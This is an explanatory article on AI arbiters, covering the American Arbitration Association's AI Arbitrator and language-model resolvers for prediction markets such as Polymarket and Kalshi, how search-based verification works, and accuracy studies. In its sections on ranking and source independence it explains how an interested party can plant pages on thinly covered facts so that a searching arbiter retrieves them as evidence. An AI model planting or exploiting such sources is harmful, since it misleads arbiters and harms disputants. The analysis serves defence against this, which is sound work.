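# Fact checking with search by AI arbiters, and the planting of sources to mislead them

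## AI arbiters and what they can look up

An AI arbiter is a system that uses a language model (a program that reads text and writes replies) to decide, or draft a decision on, a question disputed by parties with a stake in the answer. The question might be whether a building owner owes a contractor money, or whether an event that people have bet on took place. Most such questions depend on facts, which the arbiter can get from the parties or look up. Looking them up means the arbiter doesn't have to take either side's word, but the parties can publish web pages too. A planted source is a page or document that an interested party has created, altered or commissioned so that an arbiter will find it and mistake it for independent evidence.

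A record-only arbiter reads only what the parties submit. A searching arbiter can also fetch web pages or documents from some other collection. The same language model can serve in either role, depending on the tools the operator connects to it and the rules the operator sets.

### The AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a large not-for-profit provider of arbitration in the United States, opened a service called the AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The service at first took only construction disputes between two parties, on documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained the model on its own past construction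 awards (arbitrators' decisions). Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 of these were annotated.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the claimant pays $2,500 and files a claim, and the case proceeds under these rules only if the respondent agrees. The claimant then has ten business days to submit a statement, exhibits and legal authority. The respondent has ten more to answer, and the claimant another ten to reply. The software summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. The software then writes a draft award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the software picks from the association's roster, can approve the draft, edit it or rewrite any part before signing.

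The American Arbitration Association describes the software's role in two different ways. Under its rules, both parties consent to a preliminary decision by the AI Arbitrator, but on its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the association says the tool makes no case decisions on its own. Under either description, the software drafts the award, which is enough to make it an AI arbiter in the sense used here.

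On the published evidence, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is a record-only arbiter, meaning that it does not search outside the case file. The association's Rule R-6(c) bars both the software and the human arbitrator from considering any argument or evidence that no party has submitted. The product page describes the process from the parties' uploads to the final award, and no stage includes a search of the web or any other outside collection. The association's *Release Notes* for version 1.6, of July 2026, cover a chatbot that answers questions about documents but list no search feature. The evidence is slightly indirect, because R-6(c) governs what may count in the decision, not how the software works.

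A record-only model still draws on its training. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, a lawyer's commentary, describes the submissions and the model's training as everything the tool has to work from. A model trained on many construction awards brings expectations about how roofs fail and who usually pays, which neither party filed or can inspect.

The association has expanded the service during 2026 but, judging by its own documents, has not opened it to outside sources. In March it launched the Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding, simulated decision based on that party's own submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The association warns against confusing the two products in its June explanatory article, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*. Because only one party takes part, the simulator does not settle disputes. The arbitration service now takes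 commercial as well as construction cases, but still only two-party cases decided on documents alone. According to the July release notes, the platform handles only monetary claims and does not offer binding arbitration in California.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has little track record. In May 2026 the National Law Review reported a ceiling of $25,000 per claim. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), published that month by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, noted that the tool had issued no awards as of March. The association advertises 20 to 25 percent faster resolution and cost savings of 35 percent or more, but these figures cannot come from live awards, because its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* had already given them as results of early testing in October 2025, before the launch.

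The human at the end of the process can also let in outside material. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) recounts *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a party accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute. A federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation. An arbitrator who asks a chatbot with web access about a disputed fact in effect adds web search to a proceeding meant to be decided on the record alone, perhaps without noticing. R-6(c) forbids this in the association's AI-led cases because it applies to the human as well as the software.

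### Gaps in the record

Confining an arbiter to the file keeps planted web pages out, but the arbiter must still deal with facts that the file leaves open. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a relevant experiment on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Its three authors belong to Kleros, a dispute-resolution platform that uses panels of crowdsourced jurors. They gave two language models the decision rules that the human jurors had worked under and had each model rule for the customer or the company. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' decisions. A newer version, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 of the cases, and ten of the eleven changes went from the customer to the company.

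One of the changed cases concerned a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking the charge to the customer, and the two versions differed over which side should bear the loss when that evidence was missing. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had not met the burden of proof (the duty to establish one's own claim).

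The experiment does not establish which ruling was correct, and the authors, who recommend panels of several models, work for a company that sells panel decisions. It is still a fair illustration of the appeal of search, because an arbiter that could find the missing fact would depend less on a rule about who loses when the fact is missing. Search probably would not have helped in this case, because authentication logs sit on the servers of an exchange or a payment processor, and no search engine indexes them.

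### Resolvers of prediction markets

Prediction markets are the clearest case of arbiters that search. A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, typically one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. The resolver is the person, vote or program that determines whether the event happened. A language model with web access that acts as the resolver is a searching arbiter. It almost has to search, because bettors do not normally submit evidence and it starts with only the wording of the contract, often with a note on which source should settle the matter. Its accuracy can at least be checked against the outcomes that human resolvers reached.

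Bettors can be treated as disputants, even though they have no quarrel with one another and most will never learn who took the other side. Suppose someone buys 10,000 "yes" contracts at 40 cents each, for $4,000. Leaving fees aside, other traders hold the matching "no" contracts, which they bought at 60 cents each, for $6,000. If the arbiter answers yes, the first trader collects the full $10,000, and if it answers no, the others do. Both sides therefore have the same reason to care what the arbiter finds as two litigants contesting a fixed sum.

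The incentive is in some ways stronger than in an arbitration. A claimant in the association's process can win no more than the claim is worth, and the other party knows who the claimant is. A bettor may be anonymous, may join after the question has become public, and may raise the stake by buying more contracts. Someone can therefore wait to bet until they expect to be able to influence what the resolver finds.

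### A dispute about a roof

An invented case helps distinguish the different kinds of fact. A roofer replaced the flat roof of a small warehouse. The contract named a particular waterproof membrane and required all materials to be certified. The roofer could not get that membrane and in April laid a different one from a little-known manufacturer. The roof began to leak in May. The owner is withholding the last $18,000 of the price, and the roofer wants it paid. They disagree on three facts.

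- **The hail.** The roofer blames the leak on a hailstorm on 12 May. The owner denies that hail fell that day. A national weather service keeps records of such events.
- **The certificate.** The roofer maintains that a testing body certified the substitute membrane in March, before he laid it. The owner maintains that it had no certificate at the time. This is a public fact, but a thinly covered one: the product has few buyers and hardly anybody has written about it.
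- **The phone call.** The roofer recalls that the owner agreed to the substitute by phone. The owner recalls no such agreement. Nobody recorded the call, and nobody else was on the line.

A record-only arbiter can judge each of these facts only from the papers that the two sides file. The roofer can attach an extract from the weather record, and under the association's timetable the owner then has ten business days to object that the weather station is thirty miles away. If the roofer forgets to attach the extract, the arbiter must decide without the official record, even if it would have been easy to find.

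### From a claim to a verdict

A searching arbiter works through several steps between the claim and the verdict, and different people control what passes through each. Take the certificate.

The arbiter begins by turning the claim into search queries. One might combine the name of the membrane with the word "certification", and another the name of the testing body with the month. Many systems let the model read the first results and then write more queries. The operator's instructions and the model's training shape the queries, but the details in them come from the parties. The roofer's own filing supplied the product name and the date, so he can guess fairly well what the arbiter will search for. On a prediction market, anyone can make similar guesses, because the question is public from the day it opens.

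A search engine then compares each query with its index, a stored copy of the pages it has collected, and returns a list of candidates. The search company decides which pages to index and which to exclude as spam, but anyone can publish a page on the open web, including the manufacturer, the roofer and the owner. If the arbiter instead searches a closed document store, such as a company's project archive, the people with permission to add or edit files control its contents. In a contract dispute, those people may well work for one of the parties.

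The candidates usually far outnumber the documents the model will read, so a ranker scores them. A common method converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and measures how close the lists are. If *s*(*q*, *d*) is the score of document *d* for query *q*, the ranker keeps the *k* documents with the highest scores, where *k* is a small number such as five or ten. Retrieval means finding and ranking documents for a query and giving the top few to the model. The operator or the search company chooses the scoring method and *k*, while people who write pages influence the scores through what they write.

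The score measures how well a page matches the query, and a false page can match as well as a true one. Whether a page reaches the model also depends on how many other pages cover the same subject. Suppose *k* is five. If forty pages discuss the May hailstorm, a new page about it must outscore at least thirty-six of them to reach the model. If only four pages discuss the membrane's certificate, a fifth only has to outscore irrelevant pages. An interested party can therefore get a false page about the certificate to the model with much less effort than one about the hailstorm.

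Finally, the system gives the model the surviving texts, the claim and the operator's instructions, and the model writes a verdict, often with citations. How much weight the model gives a manufacturer's announcement relative to a testing body's register depends on how its developer trained it and on those instructions. The wording of each page is still its author's. If a human reviews the draft, they typically see the pages the model cited but not the ones the ranker dropped.

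In the association's process, each side can read and answer the other's filings, but neither sees the software's analysis of the key issues or the draft award. This is tolerable when everything in the draft comes from a file that both sides have read. If an arbiter fetched a page about the membrane while drafting, the owner could not point out before the award that the page belonged to the roofer's supplier.

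An arbiter checking the hail claim will probably reach the weather service's own record, which neither party helped write. For the certificate, it will find a handful of pages, and its verdict may depend on who wrote them. There is no genuine page about the phone call, so a search will return either nothing useful or an account that comes from the roofer or the owner, the only two people who know what was said.

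## When a search result independently verifies a claim

A search result independently verifies a claim if the source would probably have read differently had the claim been false, and if the party who benefits from the claim did not control what the source contains. A weather service's entry for hail on 12 May meets both conditions. The service would most likely have recorded no hail if none had fallen, and the roofer, who benefits from the claim, did not control the entry.

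Neither condition is enough by itself. The roofer doesn't control an encyclopedia article on how common hail is in late spring, but the article would read the same whether or not hail fell on 12 May. His work diary might well have read differently if no hail had fallen, provided he is honest. But then the arbiter is relying on his honesty, which it searched outside the file to avoid.

### How far one source should move the arbiter

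The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weather service records hail on 90 percent of the days when it falls on the warehouse, and on 3 percent of the days when it doesn't, because of a mistake or because hail fell only nearby. A hail entry then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.03 = 30. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the arbiter's earlier odds by this ratio. Even odds become 30 to 1, a probability of 30/31, or about 97 percent. The rule does not supply the starting odds, and an arbiter that began by giving the hail one chance in ten would end at 77 percent on the same evidence.

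The arbiter has to work out the likelihood ratio itself, even when a source offers a number. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) describes a framework in which the decision maker treats any expert report, including a computer program's output, as new information and assesses how probable that information would be under each hypothesis. If a web page gives a 99 percent chance that the membrane met its standard, the arbiter should ask how often such a page would appear for a membrane that had failed.

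The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second opinion adds anything to a first. His analysis fits search well, because the arbiter already has one opinion in hand, the party's own. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the party's assertion of it, and *Y* a page that agrees. Together, the assertion and the page have the likelihood ratio

[P(*X* | *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*)] / [P(*X* | not-*H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*)]

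where P(*X* | *H*) means the probability of *X* if *H* is true. If the page is as likely to agree with the party when the claim is false as when it is true, the two *Y* terms cancel, and the arbiter is left with the party's assertion alone. The size of those terms makes no difference: a source that repeats the party 80 percent of the time regardless of the truth adds as little as one that does so 40 percent of the time. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

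To apply the first condition more exactly, the arbiter should ask whether the source would have read differently if the claim had been false and the party had made it anyway. Goldman describes two ways a source can pass this test. Its author may have learned the fact independently of the party, as a second eyewitness does. Or the author may have started from the party's account, looked for reasons it might be wrong, and agreed only after ruling them out.

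### Consistency, repetition and recall

An arbiter can run several useful checks that are easily mistaken for verification. One is to look for contradictions within a party's own story, which involves no outside source. If the roofer's invoice shows that the membrane was delivered two weeks after he says he laid it, something is wrong, and a language model may well notice this in a large file. But finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that a story is true, because a careful liar removes them before filing.

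The arbiter may also find the party's own claim repeated somewhere else. The roofer might have described the hail on his company's website, and a supplier's newsletter might have printed his account. These would appear as separate search results, but both come from the roofer. American courts face a related problem when a witness's earlier statements match the testimony. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), as the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Prieto v. United States* recounts, the Supreme Court held that such a statement can rebut a charge of fabrication only if the witness made it before the motive to fabricate arose. By the same reasoning, a photograph of hailstones that the roofer posted on the evening of 12 May, before anyone had noticed a leak, is stronger evidence than an identical post from July. It still comes from the roofer, but he can hardly have invented the hail to escape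 blame for a leak he did not know about. The arbiter would need a trustworthy date, however, and on many web pages the publisher chooses the date shown.

A fact that the model recalls from training is a good reason to run a search, but it can't replace the search result. Asked about the membrane, the model may answer from its training that the product has a certificate, and it may be right. However, nobody can trace that answer to its source to check whether the model learned it from the testing body's register or the manufacturer's brochure. If the developer finished collecting training data before March, the model can't have learned of a certificate issued in March, so its answer about that certificate is a guess.

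### The hail, the certificate and the phone call

The three disputed facts about the roof are examples of three kinds of fact: facts that a disinterested body routinely records, public facts that few people have written about, and private facts that only the parties know.

Search can settle the first class. Under Rule 803(8) in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a court can admit a public office's record of something that an official observed under a legal duty to report, unless the opponent shows that the source or circumstances make it untrustworthy. The rule governs only what a court may hear, not how much to believe, but it relies on much the same features as the definition above, since an official with a duty to report and no stake in the roof has good reason to record what happened. The main risk with the hail record is that it doesn't match the claim. An entry from a station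 thirty miles away verifies hail at the station, and its likelihood ratio for hail at the warehouse may be far below 30. Even hail on the roof wouldn't prove that hail caused the leak.

Independent verification of the certificate depends on whether the testing body publishes a register. An entry showing that the certificate was issued in March would come from the issuer itself. It would also have the features of a business record under Rule 803(6), because someone with knowledge would have made it at or near the time, as part of a regular practice. Manufacturers presumably pay the body's fees, so it isn't wholly disinterested, but it also has a reputation to protect. If the register lists only current certificates without dates, it can't show that this one existed when the roofer laid the membrane in April. If there is no public register, any pages about the certificate probably come from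 the manufacturer and its dealers.

Search can seldom verify what was said on the phone call. Even a phone company's log would show only that the roofer and the owner spoke, not what they agreed. But suppose the owner had posted a review in April praising the roofer for finding a substitute membrane so quickly. The roofer benefits from the claim but did not write the review, and the owner would be unlikely to have written it without knowing about the substitute. So a page by one party can independently verify the other party's claim, provided the arbiter can be confident who wrote it. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence similarly lets a litigant use an opponent's own statements against that opponent.

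### When a search finds nothing

An empty search counts against a claim only to the extent that the search would have found something if the claim were true. Let *p* be the probability that a record exists if the claim is true, and *a* the probability that the search finds a record that exists. If we assume that a search never turns up a record supporting a false claim, an empty search multiplies the odds on the claim by 1 − *pa*. The table applies this to the roof, using invented values of *p* and *a* and starting from even odds each time.

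| Claim | *p* | *a* | Odds multiplied by | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hail fell on 12 May | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.145 | 13% |
| The membrane had a certificate in March | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 34% |
| The owner agreed by phone | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 50% |

Finding no hail record is fairly strong evidence that no hail fell. Finding no certificate slightly favours the owner. Finding no trace of the phone call favours neither side, so an arbiter would be mistaken to write "no evidence of agreement was found" and count this in the owner's favour. It might still rule for the owner on this point because the roofer has the burden of proof, but the search would not have contributed to that ruling.

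Rule 803(10) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has the same structure. A litigant can use a failed search as evidence that something did not happen, but only if the search was diligent and a public office regularly kept records of such events. Diligence raises *a*, and regular record-keeping raises *p*.

Many registers fall short of this. Suppose the owner argues that the roofer has a history of bad work, and the arbiter looks him up on the website of California's Contractors State License Board (CSLB). CSLB's *Contractor's License Detail* page warns that the law restricts which complaints the board may disclose, that construction-related court judgments appear only if someone has reported them to the board, and that a backlog may keep relevant information out of the database. The page lists an arbitration only if the contractor fails to comply with its terms, so a roofer who had lost ten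 arbitrations and paid each time could have a clean entry. Companies House, the United Kingdom's company registrar, similarly warns that its free online service is "not intended to be comprehensive".

A source's silence can be more telling when the source would have liked to speak. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models sources that want their audience to believe something but also need to be accurate. When such a source stays silent, it probably doesn't believe what it would like to assert. A manufacturer, for example, has a strong reason to advertise a certificate. If its product page lists the membrane's thickness, colour and fire rating but no certificate, the omission supports the owner, perhaps more strongly than a mention of the certificate there would have supported the roofer. The inference is weaker if nobody has updated the page since before March. It fails if the manufacturer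 is willing to lie, because it would then have claimed the certificate anyway.

### The argument for search

The case for letting an arbiter search rests on four premises:

1. Sources outside the parties' filings bear on the disputed fact.
2. The arbiter finds them.
3. They are independent of the parties.
4. The arbiter reads them correctly.

If all four hold, the arbiter can establish the fact without taking either side's word for it.

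Many facts have outside sources, but the disputed facts that reach an arbiter probably tend to have thin records or none. If a public recording of the phone call existed, for example, the roofer and the owner would have little left to argue about. Prediction markets have less of this problem, because whoever writes the contract can choose an event that somebody will report.

A search can also miss sources that exist. The certificate might be a scanned document on the testing body's website, under a product code that neither party mentioned. Much other material is behind a login or only on paper. An arbiter can rephrase its queries, but it has no sure way to tell whether a record does not exist or the search missed it.

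A party can deliberately attack the premise that a source is independent. A page need not disclose who paid for it or supplied its information, and the people with the most reason to write about an obscure membrane are those with a financial stake in it.

An arbiter can misread even a genuine, independent source. Weather records often use Coordinated Universal Time, so a storm over an American warehouse on the evening of 11 May can appear under 12 May. A certificate may cover a thicker version of a roofing membrane than the one the roofer laid.

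If each of the four premises has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, then all four hold about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But some failures are more harmful than others. If there is no source, or the arbiter doesn't find it, the arbiter can fall back on the parties' evidence, and little is lost as long as it doesn't read too much into the empty search. If the source belongs to a party, or the arbiter misreads it, the arbiter gets a wrong answer with a citation, and is probably more confident than if it had never searched. Most of the risk in search therefore lies in the premises about independence and reading.

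A defender of search can reply that relying on the record alone is worse, since everything in it comes from someone with a stake. That is a fair point about the hail, where the weather service is plainly a better source than either party, but it is less persuasive about the certificate. Everyone in an arbitration knows which side filed an exhibit, and the other side can answer it. A page about the membrane found through search may have neither advantage. Unless the results include the testing body's register, the arbiter may have replaced an interested source it can identify with one it can't.

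### A brochure, a news report and a register

Suppose the search turns up only the manufacturer's page, with a picture of a certificate dated March. The roofer did not write the page, so it meets the condition about control. It does much worse on the other condition, because a manufacturer wants customers to believe in a certificate whether or not one exists. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap may arise partly because companies sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Even so, good news is weak evidence when it comes from a source that almost never reports bad news. The manufacturer's page is still worth something, because forging a named body's certificate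 is riskier than making a vague boast. It is most useful for the certificate number, which the arbiter can look up with the testing body. If the number checks out, the testing body's record, rather than the manufacturer's page, verifies the claim.

A local newspaper's report that hail wrecked a new roof on 12 May, quoting only the roofer, is harder to classify. The report adds nothing to his own filing if the reporter only wrote down what he told her, because she would have printed the same story on a day without hail. But if she saw dented cars in the street or telephoned the weather service before publishing, she had one of the independent routes that Goldman describes. The words "according to the roofer" suggest that she relied on him, but many reports don't say how the reporter got the information.

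In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that the principle behind this treatment of repeated opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Repetition in a newspaper, for example, might carry some information. If an editor has stopped printing claims from people who misled her, her decision to print this one is a little evidence that it is true, even if nobody checked the hail. Her report can also pass Goldman's own test, because she is slightly more likely to print a true claim than a false one. On either view, the report is much weaker evidence than the weather record.

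An official register may record only what somebody told officials, even though it looks like the safest of the three sources. California contractors who declare that they have no employees can claim an exemption from workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work. About 100,000 license holders have such an exemption on file, according to CSLB's *Senate Bill 291 Report* (2026). In a 2022 press release, CSLB said that roughly 50 to 60 percent of licensed contractors claimed the exemption, and that its research had confirmed that many of them did use employees.

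Suppose a painter fell from a ladder and the parties dispute whether the contractor employed him. The register's entry verifies that the contractor filed a declaration, but it only repeats the contractor's own statement about whether he had employees. Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers such layers by requiring a statement inside another statement to qualify separately. In its 2026 report, CSLB proposes to review the internet and social media before granting an exemption, and to audit 5 percent of filers a year, or about 450. These checks would give some entries more support than the contractor's word, although some of the new evidence might come from his own website.

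Registers can also improve unevenly. Companies House's *Equality impact assessment for identity verification* describes a legal duty, in force since 18 November 2025, to verify the identities of company directors and of the people who control companies. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes a twelve-month transition, so for now the register of 5.48 million companies contains both verified and unverified identities. In the year to March 2026 the registrar also acted against 157,679 companies by removing information, annotating records or striking companies off. An arbiter can rely on a verified identity to check whether a named director is a real person, but the verification gives it no reason to trust the accounts that director filed.

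## How accurate searching arbiters are when nobody tampers

Most measurements of searching arbiters come from prediction markets, which supply thousands of questions with recorded outcomes. The researchers in the studies below planted no false pages, so the arbiters' sources were about as reliable as the web usually is. The better systems matched the recorded outcome in roughly 80 to 90 percent of cases. How good that is depends on who decided the outcome and which pages the arbiter could find.

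### How Polymarket settles a disputed contract

Polymarket is a prediction market whose users trade with cryptocurrency. It relies on UMA, an outside service that settles factual questions for blockchain software, to decide the outcomes of all bets except those on whether an asset's price will go up or down. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong. Anyone else then has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the contract pays out as proposed.

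A first challenge leads only to a second proposal. If somebody challenges that one too, the question goes to holders of UMA's digital tokens. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours on the chat platform Discord, where people post evidence, and then vote for about 48 hours. A Polymarket spokeswoman said 0.2 percent of contracts get this far, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*.

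Many voters have an interest in the markets they judge. The Journal linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts, and in nearly one dispute in five at least one voter had money on the outcome. Votes count in proportion to tokens, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. UMA also fines voters in the minority, so they have a reason to predict how others will vote. This usually favours the truth, because it is the obvious answer for strangers to agree on. But a voter who expects the large holders to get a question wrong can expect to lose money by voting correctly. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost.

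### Five models on 259 disputed markets

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether language models with web search would reach the same outcomes as UMA. They downloaded the records of 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found 558 disputed ones, of which 259 had reached a final outcome. They told five models to look for information from before UMA's decision and apply Polymarket's rules. Each model answered every market three times, and its majority answer counted.

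| Model | Markets in agreement with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.58%) | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.19%) | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 (88.03%) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.38%) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 185 (71.43%) | 86.10% |

With 259 markets, the sampling error on the highest figures is about plus or minus four percentage points, so the four-market gap between DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet could easily be due to chance. The 47-market gap between DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o's search version is far too large for that. An operator's choice of model could therefore change the outcome of many contracts.

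The search version of GPT-4o was much more likely than plain GPT-4o to give the same answer all three times, yet it agreed with UMA less, which shows that a model can be consistent without being right. Wen and colleagues describe their models in general as web-enabled and do not explain how each one searched, so this is probably a comparison of two ways of searching and not evidence that search made the model worse.

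In a second experiment, four models read only the rules of a market and predicted whether anyone would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 markets had drawn a dispute, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 57 percent. An operator who tried to identify the markets that would be disputed from their wording, and leave those to humans, would miss most of them.

### A contested outcome as the yardstick

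The study counts a model as right when it agrees with UMA's final settlement, but UMA's token holders may not have voted on all 259 markets. Wen and colleagues required only one dispute to include a market. Their typical sequence is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and then a resolution, and under Polymarket's rules a contract with that history never reaches a vote. The 89.58 percent agreement rate may therefore include markets settled by a second proposal that nobody challenged. Those markets were probably easier, since someone may have disputed the first proposal only because it came too early.

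Even a vote can produce the wrong outcome. DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with UMA in 10.4 percent of the markets. Suppose that UMA's outcomes were right in 95 percent. If UMA was right every time they disagreed, DeepSeek was right in 95 − 10.4 = 84.6 percent of markets. If DeepSeek was right in every market that UMA got wrong, it was wrong in only 10.4 − 5 = 5.4 percent and right in 94.6 percent. Only an independent set of answers could show where in that range its accuracy falls.

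People sometimes dispute how to apply a contract to facts they agree on. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* describes a contract on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. One side went by the date of the sale, but Polymarket said in an official bulletin that nothing had confirmed a sale within the contract's time frame. A searching arbiter could easily find the company's filing but would still have to decide which date mattered.

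Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace. The cryptocurrency news site The Defiant reported that, by the time of the Strategy dispute, Polymarket had logged more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

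The models may also have seen the answers. Wen and colleagues told them to ignore anything published after UMA's decision, but don't describe any filter that would have kept later pages out. A news report on how a contract paid out would reveal the answer, and the largest disputes attract such reports. The training data may also have included the outcomes of older markets.

Even a strict date filter would leave one strong clue, because Polymarket publishes its prices. "Yes" contracts were trading below one cent while the vote on the Strategy contract was still running. A model that found this price could have copied the traders' forecast of the vote without considering any evidence about bitcoin.

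### Three models reading the same pages

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a Yale University thesis, controlled the evidence more tightly. In this field, an oracle is a resolver. The study used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Kalshi's staff resolve contracts against sources named in advance, which makes their decisions a better standard for judging accuracy than a vote among bettors. All the markets closed in or after May 2025, a cutoff Kota chose because it came after the models' training data ended.

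For each question, a search engine fetched up to ten sources published no later than one day after the market resolved. Three models then read the same sources: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, named GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Each model alone correctly answered between 81.24 and 82.42 percent of the questions. Answering "no" every time would have scored 59 percent. Wen and colleagues do not give this baseline for their disputed markets.

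Combining the models helped only slightly. A simple majority vote scored 82.93 percent, and a vote that gave more weight to confident models scored 83.43 percent. The weighted vote beat DeepSeek V3 alone by 1.01 percentage points, or about 12 questions. Kota calls the gain significant, but tested the voting methods only against each other and against a debate between the models, not against a single model.

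Three models that made unrelated mistakes would have done much better. If each were right 82 percent of the time, all three would be right with probability 0.82³ = 0.55, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.36, so a majority would be right about 91 percent of the time. The actual models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama was wrong on 77 percent of the questions that DeepSeek V3 got wrong. Part of the reason must be that the models all read the same ten sources, so none of them could recover a fact missing from all ten.

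Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and then answer again. Accuracy after this debate was 76.11 percent, lower than for any model alone. Kota blames this on confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but the thesis's counts do not fit that explanation. Across all three models, the debate turned 45 correct answers into wrong ones and 43 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of two. The OpenAI model lost ten answers in the debate, so it must have been at about 75 percent beforehand, compared with 82 percent in the other set-up. Something else differed between the two experiments, perhaps the prompts. The result is therefore not a good reason either to abandon debate or to use it.

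The most useful part of the thesis is its proposal to send a question to a person unless all three models agree and their average confidence is high. The models met both conditions on 563 questions, or 47 percent, and were right on 97.87 percent of those, which leaves about 12 errors. The other 626 questions would go to a person.

The confidence condition is essential because agreement alone is a weak safeguard. The three models were unanimous on 978 questions but wrong on about 114 of them, which account for more than half of the majority vote's errors. A planted page would be a further danger because all three models would read it. Kota also set the confidence threshold at the median confidence on the same 1,189 questions used to measure the result, so the rule needs a test on new questions before anyone relies on the 97.87 percent.

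### Accuracy depends on the subject

In Kota's study, the weighted vote was right on 92.9 percent of the sports questions and 79.4 percent of the political ones, but on only 58 percent of the 50 questions about companies. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, found a similar pattern for Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchain applications. Their system, built on GPT-4o and web retrieval, matched 89.3 percent of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, including 99.7 percent in sports and 84.3 percent in politics. They used only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, and events with that much betting probably get plenty of news coverage too, so an arbiter asked about the roofer's membrane would probably be less accurate.

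Reported accuracy also rises when a developer leaves out difficult questions. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth* (2025) reports that the service's searching bot is about 95 percent accurate when early or ambiguous cases are excluded, and about 78 percent accurate over all markets. An earlier version was about 60 percent accurate. According to Kota, the bot compares its answers with live Polymarket prices, so part of its success may come from the traders. As of June 2025, the bot ran alongside the real process without submitting any proposals, and UMA intended humans to keep the final decision.

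### Errors that need no adversary

The simplest error occurs when a search misses the right page. One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources the search returned about the season's hosts mentioned him, and all three models answered "no". They treated an incomplete list as a complete one. An arbiter would make the same mistake if it ruled against the roofer because a dealer's list of certified products left out his membrane.

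Another question was whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would rise above a certain level during 2025. It did, but the ten sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models again answered "no" because no source reported that the index had reached that level. They had good reason not to treat a forecast as a result, but they should not have counted the lack of a report as evidence, because sources written before 2025 could not have reported the rise.

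Arbiters can have trouble with dates even when their search finds the right pages. Vass and colleagues report that their system struggled to tell whether one announcement came before another, or how many times someone had posted about a subject in a given month. News articles seldom contain such counts, and the word "yesterday" is useful only to a reader who knows when the page was written. The system did better when the researchers rewrote the questions with explicit dates.

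Models can also misread a rule in the same way. Kota describes a question about whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that a bill had become law, so all three models wrongly answered "no". Kota calls this a shared bias towards caution, but it looks at least as much like a failed search, because one report of the signing would have supplied the missing confirmation.

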